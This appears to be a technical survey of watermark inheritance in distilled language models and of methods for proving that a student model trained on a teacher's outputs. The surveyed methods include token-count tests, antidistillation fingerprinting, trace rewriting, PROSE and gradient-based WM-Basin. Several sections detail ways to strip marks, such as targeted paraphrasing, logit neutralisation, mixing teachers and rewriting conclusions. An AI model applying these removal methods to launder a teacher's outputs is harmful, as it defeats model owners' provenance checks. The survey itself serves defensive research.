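With open-weight access, the owner feeds watermarked text into the suspect model and records the token it predicts as most likely at each position. The owner then checks whether each predicted token is green, ignoring the token actually in the text. This recreates the contexts in which the teacher's watermark operated, and every position provides a prediction. An owner who didn't keep the original text can use newly generated text of the same kind, which will share many of its short contexts. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through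 Watermarking* (2025) uses the same reading test to check whether a model was trained on a set of exam questions.

With black-box access, the owner has to prompt the suspect model and score its answers. A filter discards every token whose context doesn't appear in the teacher's watermarked text. In one test with 1% of the training data watermarked, 75,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹² with the filter and 10⁻⁸ without it.

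### Duplicates and false p-values

The binomial calculation assumes that each scored token is a separate piece of evidence. If a suspect model repeats the same phrase 50 times, the green list is the same each time, so the repeats add no new evidence. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of context and next token only once.

Repetition within a single input matters even more. Suppose the owner feeds in the watermarked text "The weather is nice. The weather is". Almost any model will predict "nice", because it can copy the word from the input. If "nice" is green, the test will count it as evidence of the watermark even if the model never trained on watermarked text. The owner must therefore skip any context that has already appeared in the same input.

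Sander and colleagues checked this on a student trained only on unmarked text, for which p-values should average 0.5. When they removed repeated combinations but still counted contexts from the prompt, the black-box test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, so it would almost certainly have flagged a model that was not trained on watermarked text. The open-weight test averaged 0.053. When they also excluded contexts from the prompt, the averages were 0.42 and 0.46.

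This check can expose a gross error, but it used only one innocent student, with various keys and pieces of text. So it can't confirm that a p-value of 10⁻⁵ occurs only once in 100,000 innocent models, a figure that still depends on the theory.

### The 2024 results

The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. The watermark was KGW with k = 2, γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, strong enough that about 100 tokens of the teacher's text gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶. Sander and colleagues mixed watermarked and unmarked pairs in six proportions, from 0% to 100% watermarked, and trained a copy of Llama-1-7B on each mixture. They chose Llama 1 because its original training data differed from Llama 2's. Watermarking had no clear effect on the students' benchmark scores.

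The open-weight tests scored 225,000 predictions. The black-box tests usually scored 600,000 tokens, which took roughly 10,000 queries.

| Access to the suspect | Owner kept the maker's text | Share of training data watermarked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Open-weight | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Black-box | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Black-box | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

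Owners may also fall between these cases if they have a large archive and the student's maker used only a little of it. Sander and colleagues define the degree of supervision as the share of the archive that was used in training. The next table gives the average exponent of the p-value for the open-weight test when 5% of the student's training data is watermarked.

| Degree of supervision | log₁₀ of the p-value |
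|---|---|
| 0.1% | −5.8 ± 1.8 |
| 1% | −6.5 ± 0.9 |
| 5% | −16.0 ± 2.6 |
| 10% | below −30 |

A precise archive helps a lot, but the test still works when 99.9% of the archive is irrelevant. Another test, which needs no watermark and looks for text that the suspect model predicts unusually well, gave strong evidence only when more than about 2% of the archive was relevant.

The inherited bias was stronger the more closely the student fitted its training data. With all the data watermarked and 10,000 predictions scored, the exponent went from −21 after one pass through the data to −35 after four. Training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, which takes fewer resources, weakened the bias and moved the exponent from −32 to −11. In a student with 10% watermarked data, further training on human-written conversations weakened the mark without removing it, moving the exponent from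 −15 to −8.

Longer contexts weakened the bias most. In a black-box test on students trained entirely on watermarked text, the exponent for KGW was −44 with one token of context, −10 with two and −1.4 with four. Gumbel-max behaved similarly. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible contexts by the size of the vocabulary, so a student sees each context less often.

The owner also has to test the right kind of text. For a student trained on English, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ on English prompts, but between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² on prompts in four other languages. Sander and colleagues suggest testing several kinds of text and combining the p-values.

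These results show that the mark can pass to a student, but they don't give a true-positive rate, because Sander and colleagues repeated their tests on different pieces of text rather than on many separately trained students.

### Later tests on many more students

Chang and colleagues, who include the 2024 paper's two lead authors, have since measured how often the black-box test works. They trained 1,200 students of 24 architectures for each context length, using 1,900 watermarked solutions to maths problems. The teacher was a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, and the watermark was TextSeal. They also trained a single architecture on solutions drawn at different temperatures. A lower temperature makes the teacher choose its most likely tokens more often. The table gives the share of students that the 2024 test identified at a false-positive rate of 1%, without access to the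 text the students had trained on.

| Students | 1 token of context | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 architectures, temperature 1.0 | 52% | 29% | 7% |
| One architecture, temperature 1.0 | 43% | 25% | 9% |
| One architecture, temperature 0.7 | 16% | 12% | 2% |
| One architecture, temperature 0.5 | 7% | 2% | 2% |

At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified 29%, 12% and 1.3% of the students in the first row. These results are much weaker than expected from the 2024 p-values. The students were trained on far fewer examples, and their makers trained add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Both differences should weaken the bias. The choice of watermark seems to matter less, since with three tokens of context the test identified only 2% of the students of a KGW teacher and 10% of those of a Gumbel-max teacher.

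The temperature result is a problem for owners because whoever makes the student can often choose the temperature. At a low temperature, the teacher usually outputs its most probable token regardless of the key, so less of the watermark enters the training data.

The detection rate also depended on the teacher. With three tokens of context, the test identified 9% of the DeepSeek model's students and 10% of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but 74% of QwQ-32B's and 87% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Chang and colleagues relate the difference to how often the students repeat their contexts. As in the language experiment, the rate also varied with the subject of the prompts. With one token of context, the test identified 49% of another set of maths students when it used maths problems like those in their training, 19% when it used code and 4% when it used chat.

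Open-weight access still gives much stronger evidence. In the *TextSeal* experiments, the reading test detected Gumbel-max, SynthID and TextSeal watermarks in students of the same DeepSeek teacher. For TextSeal the p-value was about 10⁻⁸⁴, falling to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ when the test gave more weight to positions where the next token was uncertain. This was the most favourable case, since the test was run on the exact solutions the student had trained on. Chang and colleagues also tested students after further training on unmarked reasoning text. With one token of context, the open-weight test still identified 82% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 15% for the black-box test.

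The 2024 conclusion that watermarks pass to students has held up, but the black-box test has proved unreliable. Some researchers have responded by designing watermarks for students to learn, and Chang and colleagues use gradients instead of token counts to detect the watermark.

### When an innocent model looks guilty

Removing duplicates doesn't guarantee a valid p-value. The predictions of a model not trained on the watermarked text are green with probability γ on average over all keys, but each key favours some word sequences over others. If those sequences are common in ordinary language, every model will produce slightly more green tokens than expected.

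Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a green share that shifts from 0.5 to 0.505. The shift is too small to detect in a 200-token text. But over 225,000 tokens, the number used in the 2024 open-weight tests, it is 4.7 standard errors, which gives a model that never trained on the watermarked text a p-value of about one in a million.

Pan and colleagues' data seem to contain a case of this. They took a student trained on unmarked text and tested it for a SynthID watermark that used no context, and so always favoured the same tokens. The median p-value should have stayed near 0.5, but it was 0.967 with 1,000 tokens, 0.995 with 2,000 and 0.999 with 3,000. By chance, this error made a false positive less likely, but another key could have moved the p-value towards zero.

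Fernandez and colleagues try 50 keys on unmarked text, pick the one whose p-values are closest to uniform, and then check it on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. The owner has to do this before starting to watermark. A verifier with an existing key can still run the test on models that never saw the watermarked text to see what scores they get. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) builds its null distribution from such models.

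A more serious bias comes from how some schemes apply the watermark. WaterMax, for example, has the model write several unmarked drafts of a short passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens, rather than favouring green tokens one at a time. This preserves the quality of the text but invalidates the reading test.

To see why, suppose two drafts say "New York" and "Los Angeles", and consider only the second word of each. "York" is green after "New" with probability 1/2, and so is "Angeles" after "Los". WaterMax keeps a draft with a green second word whenever there is one, so the chosen second word is green 3/4 of the time. Now give the chosen text to a model that was never trained on watermarked text. Like any competent model, it predicts "York" after "New" and "Angeles" after "Los", so its prediction is also green 3/4 of the time.

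An ordinary green-list scheme avoids this problem. It favors "New" or "Los" based only on whether each word is green, not on what will follow it. The text before each position therefore carries no information about whether the obvious next word is green.

Fernandez and colleagues confirmed the bias by running the reading test on an innocent model with about 100,000 tokens of rewritten Dickens. The p-value was 0.93 for ordinary green-list text and 10⁻⁶ for WaterMax text. It was 0.76 for green-list text generated with beam search, which builds up several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Beam search also compares longer stretches of text before choosing, so a smaller bias of the same kind seems possible, and one test is not enough to rule it out.

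The black-box filter selects contexts from the same text, so it would probably have the same bias with WaterMax. An owner who wants to trace students should therefore use a watermark that works token by token.

### Filtering the training text

A student model's maker who suspects a watermark can try to remove it before training, and the easiest way is to filter the data. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, describe filtering as a threat to marks made of unusual token sequences, and hide theirs in plausible passages about invented things instead. But a statistical watermark has no odd passages to delete, and without the key the maker can't tell which texts carry it.

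Filtering for quality doesn't stop students from inheriting a watermark either. In Sander and colleagues' *TextSeal* experiments, the students trained only on complete, correct solutions without long repetitions, to problems they couldn't already solve. This filtering removed 52% to 60% of the watermarked solutions, but all three watermarks still passed to the students. Training on the filtered data raised their accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%.

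### Paraphrasing and its costs

Pan and colleagues tested three stronger ways of removing the watermark. They used GLM-4-9b-chat as the teacher, generating answers to 200,000 questions, and two Llama models with seven billion and one billion weights as the students.

- **Plain paraphrasing** runs all the training text through another model, Dipper, which rewrites it.
- **Targeted paraphrasing** first estimates which tokens the watermark favours, then makes Dipper avoid them.
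- **Neutralisation** trains on the original text, then subtracts the estimated bias from the student's logits whenever it writes.

The watermark's bias can be estimated by comparing a student's predictions before and after training on the watermarked text, averaged over many passages that end in the same tokens. What the student has learned about the subject varies from passage to passage and tends to cancel out. The watermark favours the same tokens every time, so its effect remains in the average. This method requires no knowledge of the key or the scheme, but it works only for short contexts.

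The table gives median p-values for the larger student.

| Watermark | Tokens of context | Tokens scored | No removal | Plain paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| KGW | 1 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| KGW | 2 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID | 0 | 3,000 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
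| SynthID | 1 | 30,000 | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

SynthID with two tokens of context left no detectable mark, even with no attempt to remove it. Plain paraphrasing removed the weaker marks but left the two strongest KGW marks detectable. Targeted paraphrasing removed every mark.

Pan and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that neutralisation also removes the marks thoroughly. For KGW without context, the p-value after neutralisation was 0.082 with 1,000 tokens, 0.027 with 2,000 and 0.012 with 3,000, while for an unmarked student it stayed near 0.6. If this decline continued, the p-value would be below one in a billion with 30,000 tokens. The p-values are more useful for comparing methods than as literal probabilities. Some are as low as 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸, almost certainly because the test counted the same common words repeatedly.

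Neutralisation also can't protect a student whose maker publishes the weights, because it changes the student's output but not the weights. A verifier could run the student without the correction.

However, paraphrasing takes a lot of computation. Rewriting the 200,000 answers took about 32 hours on eight H800 GPUs, and targeted paraphrasing took 37. Neutralisation took under four hours to prepare, and adds about 0.007 seconds for each token the student generates.

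Paraphrasing also lowers the student's performance. On MT-Bench, which rates written answers out of 10, the larger student scored 2.64 before training and 3.99 after training on text with a KGW watermark that used one token of context. Plain paraphrasing reduced the score to 3.40, a loss of 44% of the gain from training, and targeted paraphrasing reduced it to 2.94, a loss of 78%. In one of the SynthID tests, targeted paraphrasing left the student at 2.01, lower than before training. The losses on two multiple-choice benchmarks were usually under 10%. With neutralisation, the MT-Bench score stayed within 5% of the original.

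Dipper dates from 2023, and a better paraphraser would presumably do less damage. But a maker who already has a model that can faithfully restate the teacher's best answers may need the teacher less.

Training the student on several teachers is an easier way to avoid detection. When Pan and colleagues took half the training data from a KGW teacher and half from a SynthID teacher, the p-value for KGW rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ and the p-value for SynthID from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. With two KGW teachers whose green lists were exact opposites, the p-value rose to 0.28, though two independent companies would be unlikely to choose such keys. As they added more KGW teachers with random keys while keeping the total amount of data fixed, detection became steadily harder and the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same.

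## Designing a teacher's answers so that students learn the mark

An ordinary watermark favours green tokens without regard to what a student will learn from them, and students often inherit too little of it for a black-box test to detect. In several methods from 2026, the owner instead works out what kind of answer would leave the clearest trace in a model trained on it, and has the teacher answer that way.

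### Favouring tokens that a student will learn from

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) keep the green lists but change how much the teacher favours each token. (A different Xu led the earlier work on secret pairs.) They build on *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), a method for making a teacher's reasoning less useful as training material.

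Both methods estimate how a student would change if it trained on a particular token. The owner doesn't know the student, so a small public model serves as a proxy for it. Savani and colleagues favour tokens that would make the proxy worse at a task, while Xu and colleagues favour tokens that would make it more likely to write green tokens.

Take a single position in the text. Let q_t be the probability that the proxy gives to token t, let S be the green list, and let L be the sum of q_t over all tokens in S, which is the proxy's probability of writing a green token. A small training step on t moves the proxy's weights in the direction that raises log q_t. The resulting change in L is roughly proportional to

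Δ_t = ⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩,

the inner product of two gradients with respect to the weights. It is positive when the change that makes t more likely also makes green tokens more likely. Calculating it exactly would take a separate backward pass through the network for every token in the vocabulary, so Xu and colleagues work with the logits instead.

- Raising the logit of token i raises q_i and slightly lowers every other probability. The net effect on L is r_i = q_i · (1[i ∈ S] − L), where the bracket 1[i ∈ S] is 1 if i is green and 0 otherwise.
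- Training on t pushes up the logit of t and pushes down every logit in proportion to its token's probability. If all logits respond to training equally and independently, L changes in proportion to r_t − Σᵢ q_i r_i.
- The sum in that expression is the same for every t. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the teacher can ignore it.

This leaves the score

q_t · (1[t ∈ S] − L),

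and the teacher adds λ times the score to its own logit for t.

The assumption that logits respond equally and independently is called the isotropic approximation. Xu and colleagues prove that it holds exactly if only the proxy's last layer is trainable, because each logit then has its own weights. In a full network the tokens share weights, so training on "cold" will probably also make "chilly" more likely. The approximation therefore needs to be tested in experiments. It makes the score fast to compute, requiring only one additional forward pass through the proxy per token.

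In the earlier "weather is" example, "nice" has a probability of 50%, "cold" 30% and "mild" 20%. Only "cold" is green, so L is 0.3, and the scores are 0.21 for "cold", −0.15 for "nice" and −0.06 for "mild". A green token with a probability of 0.1% would score only about 0.0007, whereas an ordinary green-list watermark would raise its logit by the same amount as the logit of "cold".

The score also barely changes predictable text. In the "Los Angeles" example, an ordinary watermark with δ = 5 would lower the probability of "Angeles" from 99.9% to 87%. The new method with λ = 64, which reduces the teacher's accuracy by about as much, would keep that probability at 99.9%. After "weather is", both settings would make the teacher write "cold" almost every time.

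### Testing for the mark

The owner collects n pieces of text that each end in a different pair of tokens, since the pair determines the green list. With open-weight access, the owner calculates the suspect's probability of continuing each piece with a green token. With black-box access, the owner samples one token after each piece and checks whether it is green. In both cases g is the average. If the suspect has no link to the key, g should be close to γ, the share of the vocabulary that is green, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

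p = exp[ −2n(g − γ)² ].

With γ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, a green share of g = 0.51 gives p = exp(−2), or 0.14, which is too high to count as evidence. A share of 0.52 gives exp(−8), or 0.0003, because doubling the excess over γ multiplies the exponent by four. The formula is cautious; for black-box samples, an ordinary binomial test would give about 0.02 and 0.00003 for the same two shares.

The guarantee is about a randomly chosen key, so a particular key that happens to suit ordinary language can still be a problem. Xu and colleagues checked the formula on 100 students trained on unmarked answers. At every threshold, the test wrongly flagged no larger a share of these students than the p-value allowed.

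### What the mark costs the teacher

The teacher in the experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either the same Qwen model as the proxy or Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama student tests whether the method works when the owner guesses the student's architecture wrongly. The teacher answered 7,473 school maths problems (GSM8K), 8,192 prompts from conversations (OASST1) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP). In most tests the owner lacked the student's training text but had fresh answers to the same prompts. A real owner would often have to guess the prompts too.

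In one comparison on GSM8K, with teachers of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 for the new method and 0.09 for an ordinary green-list watermark. The p-value's exponent grows in proportion to the amount of text, so the ordinary watermark would need about 1.9 times as much text to reach 0.01. Neither value would support an accusation on its own. The new method also gave a better trade-off on conversations, but on code it did no better than the ordinary watermark when the owner had the student's exact training text.

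Xu and colleagues then trained 100 students on marked maths answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, with black-box access and a student unlike the proxy, the test identified 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones. The detection rate with the ordinary watermark was 24%. Since only 100 unmarked models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

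The marked teachers in this test solved 67% of the problems with the new method and 66% with the ordinary watermark. Without a mark, the same model scored 88.8% in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). Those experiments used different problems and allowed longer answers, so the comparison is approximate, but the mark seems to have lowered the score by around 20 points. In one example, a teacher with a slightly stronger mark was asked for five days' pay at $18 an hour, with ten hours of work a day and time and a half after the eighth hour. It answered $237.60 instead of $990.

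The teacher lost even more accuracy in an experiment on mixed training data. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only their answers to requests they suspect of distillation, so a student may also train on unmarked answers. They used marks strong enough to cut the teacher's accuracy from roughly 89% to 52% with the new method and 47% with the ordinary one. As the marked share of the training data fell, both marks became harder to detect in the student. The new mark remained easier to detect until the share was so small that neither gave much evidence.

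Even at these strengths, the ordinary watermark was hard to detect. Xu and colleagues trained students in five ways, including updating all the weights and compressing the base model first. For students behind a service, the ordinary watermark's typical p-value (the geometric mean over ten runs) ranged from 0.18 to 0.76. The new mark gave stronger evidence with each of the alternative methods, so its advantage doesn't depend on one way of training.

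### Accuracy can hide damage to the text

Accuracy reveals the damage on maths problems, but Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* that it can miss most of the damage elsewhere. They re-examined the French watermark of Gloaguen and colleagues, which an owner trains into the model's weights before release.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the watermark lowered accuracy on French benchmarks only from 64% to 61%. But when Hwang and colleagues had the model write stories in French, the watermark raised their perplexity from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average score given by a language model grader fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step. The original evaluation had also reported a figure as perplexity, but Hwang and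 colleagues found that its code had calculated average entropy, which rose only from 2.15 to 3.08.

Weakening the watermark from δ = 4 to δ = 2 still left perplexity at more than twice that of the unmarked model, and at δ = 1 the mark was too faint to detect reliably.

Like the score of Xu and colleagues, their remedy leaves unlikely tokens alone. The owner adds δ only to green tokens whose logit is within a distance τ of the highest one. With τ = 1, if the most likely token has a probability of 50%, a green token needs at least 18% to qualify. Hwang and colleagues prove that concentrating the bias in this way need not weaken the signal. If one green token has a probability of 20% and twenty others have 1% each, adding δ to the first token raises the green share as much as adding it to the other twenty. But adding it to the twenty makes the model choose unlikely words more often.

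The restriction leaves fewer tokens to carry the mark, so one answer may not be enough to detect it. This is a problem for recognising machine-written text, but an owner testing a model can combine many answers. Hwang and colleagues improved the trade-off between quality and detection in copies of the marked model after quantisation, pruning and fine-tuning. Distillation is a harder test because the student has to learn the mark from text.

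### Writing a secret into the reasoning

The owner can also put a short secret into the text instead of using a statistical bias. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and a student's maker usually wants these steps as training data. Ma and colleagues let the teacher answer normally, then have a second model rewrite the trace. They instruct it to keep the logical steps and the final answer, and to insert an equation such as "x137 = 666" somewhere inconspicuous. The owner later prompts a suspect model with "x137 =" and checks whether it writes 666.

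Planted triggers normally disappear in distillation, but rewriting puts both the trigger and its response in the training text.

Ma and colleagues put the equation in 10% of the traces for GSM8K and trained three students on the resulting traces. They ran 100 detection attempts on each student, and the same number on models not trained on the teacher's answers. The table gives the success rate for attempts with 20 queries each, with the false alarm rate in brackets.

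| Method | Teacher accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace rewriting | 91.0% | 100% (2%) | 99% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Inserting the equation without rewriting the trace | 88.8% | 100% (2%) | 52% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Green-list watermark | 71.2% | 0% (0%) | 0% (1%) | 88% (0%) |
| Replacing words with chosen synonyms | 88.8% | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (99%) |

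With only five queries, trace rewriting succeeded in 100%, 55% and 98% of attempts and caused no false alarms. The comparison puts the green-list watermark at a disadvantage, because it usually needs many thousands of tokens. The percentages also come from repeated attempts on the same few models, so they are little help in estimating how much the result would vary between separately trained students. The 2% of false alarms may be related to the choice of secret, since a model might write 666 anyway. A longer random string would be safer.

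The teacher's accuracy went up because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, is much larger than the teacher and corrected some of its mistakes. The owner of a leading model has no stronger model to do this. In a related experiment, where the rewriting was meant to spoil the traces as training data, a rewriter the same size as the teacher left accuracy about the same (88.1% against 88.8%). So the mark seems to lower accuracy only slightly, but the owner has to pay to run a second model on the answers.

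The obvious weakness is that anyone can read the mark. Ma and colleagues trained on about 5,200 traces, so the equation appeared roughly 500 times, and a student's maker who counted unusual strings would probably find it. They assume that the maker doesn't know the mark's text, and they tested cruder countermeasures. Paraphrasing the traces made the mark easier to detect. Deleting three tokens on either side of every equals sign didn't remove it, perhaps because the rewriter had sometimes put the equation into words. Both countermeasures also lowered the student's accuracy.

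Discarding the reasoning would remove the mark, but also most of the benefit of training on the teacher's answers. A Llama-3.2-3B student solved 57.7% of problems after training on ordinary traces and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. However, Xu and colleagues point out that some companies already hide their models' reasoning to prevent distillation. These companies would have to place the secret in the visible answer.

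### Marking the form of a conclusion

A mark in the meaning of a sentence is harder to spot than an odd equation. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a teacher to organise the last sentence of its answers in a particular way. Their method, PROSE, describes a sentence by its abstract meaning representation, a graph of its concepts and how they relate. For example, "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" use different wording but have nearly the same graph. Replacing the verbs, names and numbers with placeholders turns the graph into a template.

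The owner chooses a subject, such as school maths, and four sentence templates, which are kept secret. A separate language model writes solutions that end in sentences fitting the templates, and a parser discards those that don't match closely enough. The owner then fine-tunes the teacher on 500 of these solutions, mixed with 500 ordinary instructions and answers so that the teacher uses the templates only within the subject. Students trained on the teacher's maths answers can pick up the habit, even though the answers look ordinary.

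To test a suspect, the owner asks M new questions on the subject and counts how many conclusions fit a template, with an automated judge deciding each case. The threshold is

M · p₀ + √[ (M/2) · ln(1/α) ],

rounded up, where p₀ is the highest plausible rate of accidental matches and α is the permitted false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues asked three unmarked models 100 maths questions each and found no matches. For each model, this is compatible with a rate of up to 2.95%. With M = 100 and α = 0.001, the two terms are 2.95 and 18.58, so the threshold is 22.

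They then distilled a marked Qwen2.5-3B teacher, using 1,000 answers each time and varying the mix of maths questions and general instructions.

| Share of maths questions | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching conclusions out of 100 | 0 | 57 | 78 | 82 | 89 | 92 | 93 |

Fifty maths answers were enough to put the student far above the threshold, but a student trained on none did not inherit the fingerprint, as with the checkerboard in the toy example. However, a student's training data is much more likely to include a maths question than a secret trigger. Five other fingerprints, including secret pairs and a green-list watermark confined to maths, did not pass to the student at any share.

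The experiment used one model family and gives one result per share, so it is unclear how much the counts would vary or whether a student with a different architecture would learn the habit as quickly. The threshold also depends on the subject. On medical questions, three unmarked models matched the medical templates 7, 10 and 6 times out of 100, well above the assumed 2.95%. A model with a true rate of 10% would still reach the threshold of 22 only about three times in 10,000, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover that rate. Calibrating on the medical results would raise the threshold to about 35. The test would still work, because marked models scored at least 94 on medical questions under normal conditions. A bigger risk is that an innocent model learned a similar way of phrasing conclusions from another source, and three unmarked models are too few to estimate how common that is.

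Sun and colleagues found no loss of quality on six benchmarks, and the teacher's score on GSM8K rose from 56% to 65%. But they used about 100 questions for most of them, which is too few to detect a loss of several points. Most of the benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to longer text, as Hwang and colleagues showed.

Translating the marked teacher's answers into French and back left 79 to 90 of 100 maths conclusions recognisable, so paraphrasing the training text might not remove the mark. A more direct way to remove it would be to replace the last sentence of each answer with a standard one, such as "The answer is 42". This would keep the reasoning that makes the answers valuable, and someone would need to know only that the mark is in the conclusion.

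### Cost, knowledge and coverage

| | Antidistillation fingerprinting | Trace rewriting | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in quality | About 20 points of maths accuracy for 55% detection | No loss of accuracy with a larger rewriter | No loss seen in small tests |
| What the owner must know about the student | A proxy is enough, but works best if it matches the student | Nothing about its architecture | Nothing about its architecture, but the subject it will learn |
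| Marked share of the training data | 100% in the main tests, with weak evidence at low shares | 10% | 5% of examples from the chosen subject |

The coverage figures come from different tests, and neither 10% nor 5% has been shown to be the minimum. Ma and colleagues did not test a share below 10% in their main comparison, and Sun and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 5%.

Two of the marks need little data because a student can learn a fixed association or a way of ending an answer from a modest number of examples, whereas a green-list mark requires it to learn many small preferences. But because those two marks are so regular, the student's maker can look for them and remove them. Antidistillation fingerprinting leaves no recurring phrase or sentence form to delete, though the mistakes it introduces into the teacher's answers may arouse suspicion. An owner who marks only the answers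 sent to suspected distillers can spare most customers those mistakes, but anyone wrongly suspected will still receive them.

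## Detecting an inherited watermark through gradients

An owner can also keep an ordinary watermark and improve the test. The token-counting test detects a student's inherited bias only where the student repeats a context from the teacher's text, and it failed to detect most students accessible only through a service. Chang and colleagues developed WM-Basin, a black-box test that compares how the student's text and the teacher's text would each change the weights of a third model. The idea for WM-Basin came from an experiment on how watermarked text changes a student's own weights.

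### A faint direction in the weights

They trained two copies of the same model on a teacher's maths solutions. One copy learned from watermarked solutions and the other from unmarked ones, with the same teacher, problems and training settings. Let Δ_total be the change in the first student's weights and Δ_task the change in the second's, each a list with one number per weight. The part of the first change that does not lie along the second is

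Δ_wm = Δ_total − ( ⟨Δ_total, Δ_task⟩ / ‖Δ_task‖² ) · Δ_task.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Training on unmarked text changes them by Δ_task = (3, 4), and training on watermarked text changes them by (3.4, 3.7). The inner product of the two changes is 25, which is also the squared length of Δ_task, so the formula subtracts Δ_task once and leaves (0.4, −0.3). This remainder is perpendicular to Δ_task and a tenth as long.

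Chang and colleagues then moved the watermarked student's weights in steps along each direction and ran the open-weight token test at every point. A small step along the watermark direction made the watermark undetectable, but the weights could move much further along the task direction without hiding it. They call the region where the watermark stays detectable the watermark basin. Because the basin is wider along the task direction, they expected later training, which mainly changes how well a student does its tasks, to leave the watermark in place.

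The map comes from one student and one key. Δ_wm also probably contains more than the watermark. The two students were trained on different solutions to the same problems, so their weights would have differed somewhat even without a watermark. Training two students on separate sets of unmarked solutions would show how much of the rest of Δ_wm this explains.

### Turning text into gradients

A black-box verifier can't see the suspect's weights, so WM-Basin uses a small public model, the probe, that has no link to the watermark. For a prompt x and an answer y, the verifier calculates

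g(x, y) = ∇ log q(y | x),

where q is the probe's probability for the answer. The gradient is the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. The verifier never actually moves them.

In the "weather is" example, the gradient of a text containing "the weather is cold" would make the probe more likely to write "cold" after "the weather is". The probe uses the same weights in every context, so a text containing "the weather was cold" probably has a similar gradient. This may be why the method doesn't need exact repeats.

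The verifier sends the suspect about 1,900 prompts and averages the gradients over the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million tokens in all. The teacher then answers 512 other prompts under the claimed key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys. The decoys come from the same random generator as the claimed key, but the owner has never used them. This gives one average gradient for the suspect and one for each of the 1,000 keys. None of the prompts appeared in the student's training data. Because the test requires running the teacher under new keys, an outsider needs the owner's help to carry it out.

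The probe in the main experiments was Qwen2.5-3B with add-on matrices, which Chang and colleagues first trained on about 450 unmarked answers from the teacher. They computed gradients only for these matrices and shortened each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. The probe doesn't have to belong to the suspect's model family. In a difficult setting, Llama probes identified 67% to 72% of Qwen students and Qwen probes identified 69% to 89%. Without the add-on matrices, the default probe identified only 6%.

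### Removing what all models share

Any two sets of maths solutions have similar gradients, because training on either would make the probe better at writing maths. This similarity hides the much smaller differences between keys. To remove it, the verifier collects answers from 43 public models with no link to the watermark, at three temperatures each, and calculates an average gradient for each model and temperature, 129 in total. Principal component analysis then finds the 100 directions in which these gradients vary most.

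If the columns of U are those directions, the verifier replaces each gradient Δ with

Δ′ = Δ − U Uᵀ Δ,

which has no component along any of them. The score of key k is the cosine of the angle between what remains of the suspect's gradient and what remains of the key's:

S(k) = cos(Δ′_suspect, Δ′_k).

Without this step, many unrelated models happen to give answers that resemble those for certain keys. At a 5% threshold, a typical key flagged none of the 129 sets of answers from unrelated models, but a key at the 95th percentile flagged 38% to 44%. Removing the 100 directions made these rates much more similar across keys and raised the share of students identified from 70% to 92% with one token of context.

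### Ranking the claimed key among decoys

A cosine of 0.05 means nothing by itself, so the verifier looks only at how the claimed key ranks. If b of the M decoys score at least as high as the claimed key, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (M + 1).

When the claimed key outscores all 999 decoys, b is 0 and p is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If four decoys score higher, p is 0.005. This works because, if the suspect's text has no link to the claimed key, that key is one of 1,000 random draws and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

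*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) explains why the formula adds 1. Dividing b by M would give a p-value of zero for a top rank, even though one innocent model in 1,000 will produce one by chance.

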